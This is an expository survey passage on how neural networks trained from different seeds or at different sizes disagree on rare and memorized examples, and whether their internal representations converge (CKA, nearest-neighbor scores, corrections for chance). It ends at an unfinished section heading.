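Models can disagree little on average and still differ greatly in particular abilities. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Single-layer networks failed this test in every run, whatever their width, despite perfect accuracy on numbers of familiar length. Successful runs appeared suddenly once networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs still failed at those sizes. The share that succeeded rose gradually as networks grew larger.

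Agreement between runs can first fall and then rise as more of them acquire an ability. If a share $p$ of runs acquires it, two random runs differ in it with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% when one run in ten succeeds, 50% when half do, and 18% again when nine in ten do. A developer who trains one model at each size would see a sudden jump in ability at some size, but with another seed the jump could come at a different size.

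The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any digit of the answer, which changes smoothly with the model's predictions. The split was therefore not an artifact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. Training such models many times from scratch would have been too expensive, so they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with 80 random replacements for each mixture. When questions made up 10% of the text, the models with 0.5 billion parameters formed two groups. One group scored near 0% because its models had not learned to answer in the required format. The other scored 25%, the level expected from guessing, or higher. The models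 with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or more.

This is weaker evidence about seeds than full retraining would be, because all runs of the same size shared most of their initial weights. The comparison of sizes is also imperfect, because the larger models made five passes through the data and the smaller ones made two. The larger models also split into two groups when the mixture contained fewer questions, and all 80 of the smaller models learned the format when questions made up more than 20% of the mixture.

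## Why disagreement persists on rare and memorized examples

Fehlauer and colleagues found that language models trained from different seeds differ most on infrequent words. Low loss forces models to agree only on average, and rare inputs hardly affect the average. The training set also contains few examples of these inputs, so many different functions fit all of them. Enlarging the network doesn't change how often an input occurs or how many examples of it there are.

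### Subpopulations seen only once

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as the species within the class "bird". A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. Feldman assumes that for many subpopulations, a learner cannot predict the label well until it has seen at least one member.

Suppose a training set of 10,000 photographs includes a single kiwi, labeled "bird". Kiwis have no visible wings, so without this photograph some runs might classify them as rodents. One photograph is not enough to tell how often kiwis will appear in future inputs. If they make up one in 10,000, learning the label adds 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, but if they hardly ever appear again, it adds almost nothing.

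Suppose 100 subpopulations each have a frequency of one in 10,000, and 10,000 others each have a frequency of one in a million. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 37 of the more frequent subpopulations and 99 of the rarer ones will appear exactly once. Learning all 136 labels can raise accuracy by 0.38 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 37 more frequent subpopulations. A learner can only get this gain by also fitting the 99 labels that add almost nothing to accuracy.

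Feldman proves that for each training example that is the only one from its subpopulation, failing to fit it raises a learner's expected error above the lowest possible by at least a fixed amount. In one calculation with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten classes, a learner that does not fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the lowest possible.

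Even the best learner has an error of about 15% in this case. About 17% of new inputs come from subpopulations missing from the training set, and the learner can only guess their labels. Two runs that guessed independently would disagree on nine tenths of these inputs, or 15% of all inputs, however large the networks were. To agree more often, they would need to share a bias, such as giving an unfamiliar animal the label of the familiar animal it most resembles.

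### Measuring memorization

Feldman calls a label memorized if the learner fits it well but could hardly have predicted it from the rest of the data. The memorization score of example $i$ in a training set $S$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[f_S(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr[f_{S\setminus i}(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $f_S$ is a network trained on the whole set and $f_{S\setminus i}$ a network trained on the set without that example. The probabilities are over seeds. If every run gives the correct label when the example is in the training set, and 30% of runs do so when it is missing, the score is 0.7.

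Computing memorization scores directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained each network on a random 70% of the training set. About 70% of the networks therefore trained on any given example and the rest did not, so they estimated its score as the difference in accuracy on that example between the two groups. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet.

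About 32% of ImageNet training images had a score of at least 0.3, and about 36% of those in CIFAR-100 had a score above 0.25. Memorization played a much smaller role on MNIST, where images vary little and each class has many examples. Images with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for test images on which accuracy rose by at least 15 percentage points when one particular memorized image was in the training set.

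| Data set | Test images that depend on a memorized image | Share of the test set | Of these, images that depend on exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Removing the training images in these CIFAR-100 pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 dependent test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, almost entirely because of those 888 test images. This is good evidence for Feldman's argument, although some of the pairs are near-duplicates or photographs from one series. The evidence from removing all memorized images is weaker. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of training images with high memorization scores lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6.

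Memorization scores depend little on the training run. When Feldman and Zhang repeated their CIFAR-100 estimates with new subsets and seeds, nearly the same images had high scores. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) used a different estimate for text classifiers and also found similar rankings of training examples across seeds. In the most memorized tenth of negative film reviews, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 15% in the least memorized tenth. Separate runs thus have trouble with the same examples, but they may give different answers on those examples when they are left out of training.

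### Agreement on the example and disagreement elsewhere

Once a memorized example is in the training set, nearly every run gives it the same label, but the runs need not agree on other inputs. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, show this in an extreme case. They trained 20 convolutional networks from different initial weights on the CIFAR-10 training images, using the same random labels for every network.

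All 20 networks fitted the training labels almost perfectly. On test images, their predictions grew more confident during training but also disagreed more. Across seeds, the predicted label for each test image was uniformly distributed over the ten classes, so two runs would agree on about 10% of test images, the rate expected by chance. The runs would have agreed if they had all given each test image the label of its most similar training image, using the same measure of similarity. With the true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and test images.

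Real rare examples are less arbitrary than random labels, because a kiwi still resembles other birds in some ways. One can measure how far runs agree on such an example by training them without it. The memorization score alone does not determine this agreement, as the table shows for four imaginary photographs of birds. The table assumes that every run labels a photograph correctly when that photograph is in the training set.

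| Predictions of runs trained without the photograph | Share correct | Memorization score | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| all "bird" | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| half "bird", half "airplane" | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| all "airplane" | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| "airplane", "frog", "deer" and "cat", a quarter each | 0% | 1 | 75% |

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, trained 2,000 networks at each training-set size, from 10% to 90% of the available data, and measured the share that classified each image correctly. The share was high for typical images even with little data. For the most irregular images, it stayed low even with 90% of the data and was sometimes below chance, which means the networks were not guessing evenly among the classes. Jiang and colleagues explain that as the training set grows, its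 regularities pull ambiguous images toward the wrong class. More data can therefore make networks agree more on an image's class without making them correct.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured agreement separately from accuracy. Their consensus-consistency score is the share of training runs that give the most common prediction for an image left out of their training sets, whether or not that prediction is correct. They also measured prediction depth, which is how early in a network the prediction is settled. At each layer, they classified an image by the labels of the 30 training images with the most similar representations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this classification always matches the network's final answer.

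Different runs usually agreed on images with a low prediction depth and tended to disagree on those with a high depth. Most of these experiments varied the training subset along with the seed, but the relation also held for 25 networks trained on the full training set. There, a test image's prediction depth in one network predicted how much the other 24 agreed on it.

An image can have a different depth when it is in the training set than when it is missing. By comparing the two depths, Baldock and colleagues identified four extreme kinds of image:

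| Kind of image | Examples from the class "bird" | Runs trained without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | small garden birds | agree and are nearly always right |
| Looks like a different class | birds in flight against a blue sky | agree and are nearly always wrong |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | ostriches | agree much less and are often wrong |
| Ambiguous | unclear photographs, rare subgroups | agree much less, with predictions that can depend strongly on the seed |

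Mislabeled images usually look like a different class than their label. Runs trained without these images mostly agree on a label for them, which may be the one a person would choose. On held-out data, runs disagree mostly on ambiguous images and rare subgroups.

Networks disagree more when their training samples also differ, because each sample contains different rare examples. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026) found that resampling the training data changed the predicted class of 8.0% to 21.8% of test molecules across nine chemistry data sets. Averaging several networks trained on the same sample with different seeds did not reliably reduce these changes.

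### What larger image classifiers memorize

In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) estimated memorization scores for networks of different sizes. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose as depth increased from 8 to 20 layers, then fell slightly as it increased to 110. Up to 20 layers, accuracy on training images rose faster than accuracy on held-out images. Deeper networks already fitted nearly all their training images, so only held-out accuracy could still improve, which lowered the score. On ImageNet, even the largest network did not fit all its training images, and the average score kept rising with size.

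Individual images differ greatly, which the average does not show. The table gives the share of CIFAR-100 training images whose scores followed each pattern as the networks grew. It reports these shares for two thresholds, and changes below the threshold were not counted.

| Memorization score as networks grow | Changes below 0.05 ignored | Changes below 0.1 ignored |
|---|---|---|
| stays about the same | 24.3% | 39.5% |
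| rises | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| rises, then falls | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| falls | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

The paper's abstract states that memorization falls for most examples, but these counts do not support that. Even including examples whose scores rise first and fall later, the share is only 29% to 46%.

Larger networks also had more scores close to 0 and more close to 1, which suggests that their runs agree more about which held-out images they get right. Suppose ten images all have a score of 0.5, and every run fits them when they are in the training set. When an image is held out, half the runs get it right, so two runs differ in correctness half the time. If instead five images have a score of 0 and five a score of 1, the average is still 0.5, but every run gets the first five right and the other five wrong when they are held out. This inference is limited because runs that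 are all wrong about an image can still choose different labels. The runs in this study also differed in their training subsets.

Many of the images with rising scores were mislabeled or showed objects from more than one class. Lukasik and colleagues found that the largest network's predictions for some of these images were arguably as reasonable as the official labels. For such images, a higher score may mean that larger networks agree on a sensible answer unless training forces them to give the official one. The images whose scores fell, or rose and then fell, were mostly hard but correctly labeled. Larger networks learned to predict these labels from other images, so their runs have to agree more.

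*When Do We Not Need Larger Vision Models?* (2024) compared two sizes of vision transformer and found a similar pattern. Some of the ImageNet images on which the larger model improved most showed objects in rare forms, such as a television in a sculpture. Others were ambiguous, and the larger model had memorized their official labels. The paper counts only the rare forms as evidence of better generalization. It examined selected images and did not measure how common each kind was.

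### Which passages language models memorize

Wei, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) that researchers define memorization inconsistently. For language models, the usual test is to give a model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues the passage word for word. This shows whether the model can reproduce the passage, but not whether it had to see the passage in training to do so.

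Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, applied the test to 20 models from six families, using 32-token prompts and 32-token continuations. In every family, the share of passages reproduced rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Larger models also reproduced passages made of less frequent tokens. Code and other highly structured text made up most of what many of the models memorized, but the share of ordinary prose rose with model size, from 5.5% of memorized passages in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to 8.6% in the 12-billion-parameter one.

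Larger models memorize most of what smaller ones do, along with additional examples. The table combines counts from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) with a Pythia comparison from *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023).

| Models compared, by parameters | Smaller model's passages that the larger also memorized | Larger model's passages that the smaller also memorized |
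|---|---|---|
| 125 million and 6 billion | 94% | 31% |
| 1.3 billion and 6 billion | 90% | 63% |
| 2.7 billion and 6 billion | 88% | 72% |
| Pythia, 70 million and 12 billion | 95.6% | 19.7% |

The 6-billion-parameter model failed to memorize about a tenth of what the 1.3- and 2.7-billion-parameter models memorized. Some of this difference may be due to the random seed rather than model size. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found that models from repeated training runs completed a similar number of passages but had only a core of them in common. Chen and colleagues also see some randomness in memorization, since models memorized some low-frequency passages and failed to memorize some high-frequency ones.

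Different models complete some of the same passages partly because the text is easy to predict. Liu and colleagues removed from a model's training data every passage it had completed, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of those passages. Some had near-duplicates left in the data, and others followed simple patterns such as counting. When Liu and colleagues also removed partial matches, the retrained model completed only about 1%. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) corrects for how likely a continuation is in general. For names of four tokens, up to 90% of the continuations that models could reproduce were merely common. The memorized share generally fell as models grew, so larger models may agree on more passages partly because they predict ordinary text better.

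Two models can disagree sharply within a passage that only one of them has memorized, and models from different developers can differ greatly in how much they memorize of even a famous book. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), models of similar size memorized the same book to different degrees, even when the evidence strongly suggested that all of them had trained on it. The amount memorized also varied more from book to book in larger models. In extreme cases, such as *Harry Potter*, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had memorized the entire book.

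### Whether the disagreement shrinks or moves

Larger networks can disagree less on rare inputs when related examples contain enough information to determine the answer. This is probably true of the images whose memorization scores fall. In text, larger models memorize rarer passages, and training runs are likely to differ most on passages near the limit of what the models memorize. When the data don't determine the answer, larger networks can agree more only through a shared bias.

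More training data reduces disagreement, but how much depends on how many rare subpopulations there are. In Feldman's example with 50,000 subpopulations, ten times as many training examples would lower the share of new inputs that belong to unseen subpopulations from 17% to 2.4%. But a broader collection of data may also contain new subpopulations. If the total number of subpopulations also grew tenfold, the share would fall only to 15%. Most of the remaining disagreement would concern rarer subpopulations than before.

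Wrong labels have different effects in common and rare subpopulations. In a common one, a model can infer the right label from the other examples, so fitting a wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm. Feldman shows that when a subpopulation appears only once in the training data, the best strategy is to fit its label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. If the label is wrong, every run learns the same wrong label for that example, and runs that apply it to the rest of the subpopulation make the same error there.

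How much a network fits wrong labels depends on how often it sees them. In Attri and Guth's experiments, each image had to appear about $34.7+b/n$ times before a network fitted 95% of the random labels, where $n$ is the number of images and $b$ is roughly 75,000. This gives about 36 passes for the full training set and 59 for a sixteenth of it. Such networks could hardly memorize arbitrary labels in a single pass, which may be one reason runs agree better in online training. With many passes, a network can fit the wrong labels, and this may change its predictions for nearby inputs differently in each run.

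Text that occurs many times in a corpus is an exception, because a model trains on it repeatedly even in one pass. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* shows that the share of passages a model can reproduce rises with the number of copies. Repetition should therefore make runs agree on the repeated passage, even if it doesn't make them agree on other text about the same subject.

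Changing the training target can reduce the need to memorize. In distillation, a smaller network learns from a larger network's predictions instead of the official labels. Lukasik and colleagues found that this reduced memorization and improved accuracy on held-out images. Of the CIFAR-100 images whose memorization scores fell, 97% were images that larger networks memorize more. Such images are often ambiguous or mislabeled. Two networks distilled from the same larger network would have the same target for these images, but the study did not test whether they agree more.

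## Whether representations grow more alike with size

The disagreement on rare examples is in networks' outputs, and their internal representations could follow a different trend. Some researchers compare the representations of networks that have one architecture but different seeds, and do so at several sizes. Others compare existing models that have different architectures or training data. Only the comparison between seeds isolates the effect of size, because larger models from different developers usually also have more data, longer training or a newer design.

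### Wider networks trained from different seeds

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The networks within a group differed only in their initial weights, and the groups differed in the number of channels per layer. To compare two layers, they used a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis,

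$$d=1-\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the correlation between the $i$-th pair of matched directions and the weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much of the layer's activity that direction accounts for. The weights matter because many directions keep changing long after a network's accuracy has settled. A plain average counts these directions as much as the ones the network relies on.

Wider networks had representations closer to each other than narrow ones did. They were also more accurate, and the correlation between test accuracy and distance was −0.96. Width could cause both, so this doesn't show that similar representations cause higher accuracy. Even when all the networks generalized well, the distances between them in later layers were still well above zero.

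Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, also found that wider networks learn more similar representations. They measured this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which they introduced for comparing networks. Similarity stopped rising at fewer channels in early layers than in later ones. Networks trained on different datasets were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones.

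They preferred CKA because canonical correlation cannot distinguish layers that have as many units as there are test inputs. If the activations of two such layers form invertible square matrices $X$ and $Y$, then $X(X^{-1}Y)=Y$, so the invertible linear map $X^{-1}Y$ turns $X$ into $Y$.

Width can make layers more alike even without training. Suppose a layer takes 100 uncorrelated input features of equal variance and multiplies them by random weights. With many test inputs, the CKA between two such layers of $N$ units with independent weights is about

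$$\frac{N}{N+101}.$$

The CKA between two layers with random weights from different seeds is 0.50 for 100 units, 0.91 for 1,000 and 0.99 for 10,000. The random weights average out in a wide layer, so its table of similarities approaches the table for the inputs themselves, which is the same for every seed. Part of the rise in CKA with width could therefore come from averaging rather than learning.

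Morcos and colleagues pointed out a related effect for canonical correlation in very wide networks. They reduced it by comparing a random subset of 128 channels from the final layer at every width. This kept the number of compared units constant, although the earlier layers still became wider.

### Layers that form a block unique to each network

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found an exception to the trend. They trained ResNets of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and first compared the layers within each network. Very wide or deep networks had what they call a block structure, a long run of layers, mostly later ones, with almost the same representation. It appeared in every training run, though its size and position varied.

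When different networks were compared, layers outside the blocks were often similar across widths and depths, but the representation inside the block was unique to each network, even when only the seed differed. In the layers inside the block, larger networks were less similar across seeds than smaller ones.

Inside a block, a single direction accounts for most of the variance, and each layer passes this direction on to the next. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it from the representations, the block nearly disappeared. A formula for CKA shows why one direction can have such a large effect. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of one layer along its $i$-th principal component, $u_i$ the normalized values of that component on the test inputs, and $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ the same quantities for the other layer. Then

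$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

Suppose each of two layers has one direction with 90% of the variance and ten more with 1% each. CKA is 0.001 if the ten weak directions match exactly but the strong ones are unrelated to anything in the other layer, and 0.999 if only the strong directions match. Two networks can therefore share many features even when CKA between their blocks is low. The dominant direction may also matter little to the output, since Nguyen and colleagues deleted some layers inside a block with hardly any loss of accuracy.

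### Size relative to the amount of data

To test whether the blocks come from size itself, Nguyen and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and reduced the training set. With less data, blocks appeared in narrower networks that had none when trained on the full set. The blocks therefore depend on how large the network is relative to its training data.

This may explain why the earlier studies found the opposite trend. Widening a network helps different seeds arrive at the same features as long as the data can determine what the extra units should represent. Once the network has far more capacity than the data can determine, how it uses the excess depends on the seed, as with the free coefficients of a high-degree polynomial.

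Morcos and colleagues found some support for this by training five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with one fixed set of random labels, until both groups had almost no training error. Early layers were equally similar across all the networks. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were clearly more similar to each other than those trained on random labels, which were no closer to each other than to the networks trained on true labels. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so each network memorized them in its own way.

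At the other extreme, Vyas and colleagues trained networks mostly on fresh data, and the similarity tables of the hidden layers were consistent across large widths. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because the studies used different networks and measures. A more direct test would vary both width and the amount of data, and measure the similarity between networks trained from different seeds at every combination.

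### Different models that solve more tasks

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and data. They sorted the models by how many tasks each could solve in a standard set of visual tests, then measured how many nearest neighbors the models' representations shared on photographs of places. The models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, which is a trend with ability rather than size.

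"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compares vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Each vision model processed the images, and each language model processed the captions. The two models' similarity score was the average share of an image's ten nearest neighbors in the vision model that were also its caption's nearest neighbors in the language model. The score rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text, and better vision models also scored higher. CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, scored higher than other vision models, but their scores fell after further training to classify ImageNet images.

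This is the strongest evidence for convergence. Most of these vision models were trained without text and the language models without images, so copying is unlikely to explain the similarity between their representations. Huh and colleagues suggest that ability matters because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1. On average, an image and its caption shared only 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbors, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. Some of the gap arises because a short caption omits most of what an image shows. In a separate test, more detailed captions raised the scores.

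### Similarity expected by chance

Gröger and colleagues question how much of the measured trend is real, because CKA between unrelated representations rises with width. Shi and colleagues give its exact average after randomly shuffling which inputs belong together:

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two layers. The effective dimension is the number of directions if all have equal variance, and smaller if a few directions dominate. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 50 have an average CKA of 0.05. With an effective dimension of 400, the average is 0.39. A family of models whose effective dimension rises with size would therefore appear to converge even if its members had nothing in common.

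Depth adds to the problem, because Huh and colleagues reported the highest score among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

The correction repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of the best pair of layers, on shuffled inputs. If $s$ is the original score and $\tau$ the threshold that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

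$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's ability. Procrustes distance measures how far apart two representations remain after one is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible.

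| Measure | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbor score | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The upward trend in neighbor similarity remained after correction because the chance level of that score does not depend on width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. Even among close neighbors, the exact distances did not match. A version of CKA that counts only nearby inputs showed no similarity after correction.

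### Whether the trend in CKA really disappears

Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove a real trend. The threshold $\tau$ depends mainly on the layers with the largest effective dimension, because they have the highest scores by chance. These may not be the layers that are most similar in the original comparison, so the correction can subtract the chance level of some layers from the similarity of others.

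Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a large model has a best score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.35. The corrected scores are 0.38 for the small model and 0.31 for the large one, so the correction reverses their order. This happens even if the layers that produced the score of 0.55 have a low chance level of their own.

Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. They measured the trend by the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over vision models. A value of 1 means that CKA always rises with size, and −1 means that it always falls.

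| Family | Parameters | Trend in CKA, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 billion to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 billion to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 billion to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held in Pythia, where CKA rose faster than the chance level, but disappeared or reversed in the other families. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, halfway through the networks or at the end, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. This is the best argument that overall geometry may still be converging.

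This evidence is not conclusive, however. On LLaMA-1, correcting each pair of layers separately and then choosing the best pair also reversed the trend, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, so a trend in either could easily be due to chance.

The trends also depend on how one prepares the activations. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each activation vector to length 1. With clipping, the trends for BLOOMZ halfway through the network were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the nearest-neighbor score. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. A few extreme activations can therefore determine whether larger models in this family appear to become more or less similar, even by the score that holds up after the correction for chance.

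### Shared neighbors and exact distances

CKA differs from the nearest-neighbor score in two ways. It covers all pairs of inputs, not only close ones, and it depends on exact similarities, not only on which inputs are closest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences.

To compare global structure without using exact distances, You and colleagues build a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the proportion of links the two trees share. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this score generally rose with model size after correction for chance, as the nearest-neighbor score did. They conclude that global structure also converges if it is measured by which inputs are connected rather than how far apart they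 are.

They then required the distances to match as well. Each shared neighbor or link counts with a weight of

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{t}\right),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its distances in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller $t$ makes the requirement stricter. If the distances are 0.50 and 0.55, the weight is 0.91 for $t=1$ and 0.39 for $t=0.1$, but almost zero for $t=0.01$.

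| Tolerance $t$ | Nearest-neighbor score kept | Spanning-tree score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

These figures are roughly what one would expect if the distance to a shared neighbor typically differed by 10% to 20% between the two models. That is fairly close agreement, so the low scores at strict tolerances do not mean that the distances are unrelated. For both scores, however, similarity rose less with model size as the tolerance became stricter. At the strictest tolerance You and colleagues used, 0.0001, hardly any shared neighbors count, so noise could also hide a trend.

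Shi and colleagues object that the spanning tree adds little to the evidence from neighbors. The shortest link from each input always belongs to the tree, so two models that agree on nearest neighbors must also share many tree links. In the pairs they studied, these shortest links made up about 88% of all shared links. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that their number rises with model size. The spanning-tree scores are therefore weaker evidence of global convergence than they appear.

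### Larger evaluation sets

With only 1,024 images, an image may have the same nearest neighbor in two models because the set contains nothing closer. If the set contains two photographs of cars, each is likely to be the other's nearest neighbor in any reasonable model. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images and captions. In a set this large, a vision model may match a photograph of a car to one of a car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car, and both matches are sensible.

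For one vision model and one language model, the score with ten neighbors fell from 0.135 on 1,024 images to 0.008 on 15 million. With a single neighbor, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. On the larger sets, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so using more images does not automatically cause such a fall.

The tendency of better language models to be closer to the vision model also depended on the size of the set. On one million images, Koepke and colleagues found no such trend when they compared the ten nearest neighbors. When they compared the nearest 1% of the set, as in the original test, the scores were stable and the trend returned. They conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Their strongest argument is that identical representations would have the same neighbors at every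 scale, so agreement on broad categories alone is not convergence to a single representation.

Shi and colleagues do not dispute the fall, but attribute at least part of it to the size of the test set. The ten nearest of 15 million images are much closer to the original image than the ten nearest of 1,024, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. In their experiments, they increased the evaluation set 64-fold, from 256 to 16,384 captioned images. The table gives approximate values calculated from the typical rate of decline for each kind of pair.

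| Models compared | Share of the ten-neighbor score kept |
|---|---|
| Unrelated representations | 2% |
| A vision model and a language model | 9% |
| Two vision models | 42% |
| Two Pythia models trained from different seeds | 96% |

The 410-million-parameter Pythia models agreed almost as well on fine distinctions as on coarse ones. Models with the same architecture and training data can therefore share much more detailed structure than models trained on different kinds of data. The result does not show whether this agreement rises with size, because all the models compared were the same size.

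Better captions closed only part of the gap between vision and language. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs with another model's help, but similarity stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models then reached 83% to 92% of the similarity between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by the rank correlation of all pairwise distances. The measures differ because CKA gives most weight to a few dominant directions, as in the block structure. Three directions carried 80% of the weight here and mostly reflected broad differences between categories.

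Newer language models also weaken the original trend. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, many released after the study by Huh and colleagues, on the original 1,024 images. They then extended the earlier trend lines to the newer models. For four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the lines predicted the newer models' similarity less accurately than the average similarity of those models would have. Similarity seemed to have levelled off while ability kept rising.

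On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. The vision model could also limit the scores, since Koepke and colleagues kept it fixed while the language models improved. They found the same levelling off with four sizes of that model, but did not test improving both kinds of model together.

### Trained and untrained language models

Shuffling the inputs removes similarity between unrelated representations, but not similarity that two networks have before training. Usama and Chang (2026) measured that remaining similarity directly in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They studied 16 language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For 14 of the models, with up to 14 billion parameters, they also tested versions with random weights.

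| Models compared | CKA | Share of five nearest neighbors in common |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.864 | 59.2% |
| Trained | 0.612 | 43.5% |

The untrained models were more alike by both measures. Chance cannot explain the result for neighbors, because two unrelated representations would share only about 0.6% of their neighbors. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity of untrained models to their shared transformer design, and conclude that training drives models apart. Another likely reason is that random layers largely preserve the similarities between their inputs, as in the calculation for wide layers. Two problems with many words in common would then be close together in any untrained model.

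This is the strongest evidence against treating high similarity as proof that models have learned the same thing, but it does not show that trained models have learned nothing in common. The score would not distinguish two untrained models that are alike because both still reflect the wording of the problem from two trained models that are alike because both represent its meaning.

Similarity between the trained models also depended strongly on the layer. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where they could predict better than chance whether its answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, so the later layers probably account for most of the difference from untrained models. Comparing only the most similar pair of layers, as Huh and colleagues did, can miss such a difference.

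The models were also more alike on problems most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830). This is the opposite of what one would expect if models became similar by representing the world correctly. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has fewer correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

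Adding the models with 70 billion and 72 billion parameters reduced the overall gap between hard and easy problems only slightly, from 0.067 to 0.062. These comparisons use CKA without a correction for chance and only about 200 problems in each group, so the exact values are uncertain. The experiment with untrained models does not measure a trend with size either. Finding out how much of such a trend comes from learning would require comparing trained and untrained networks at every size.

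## What matching outputs imply about the final layer

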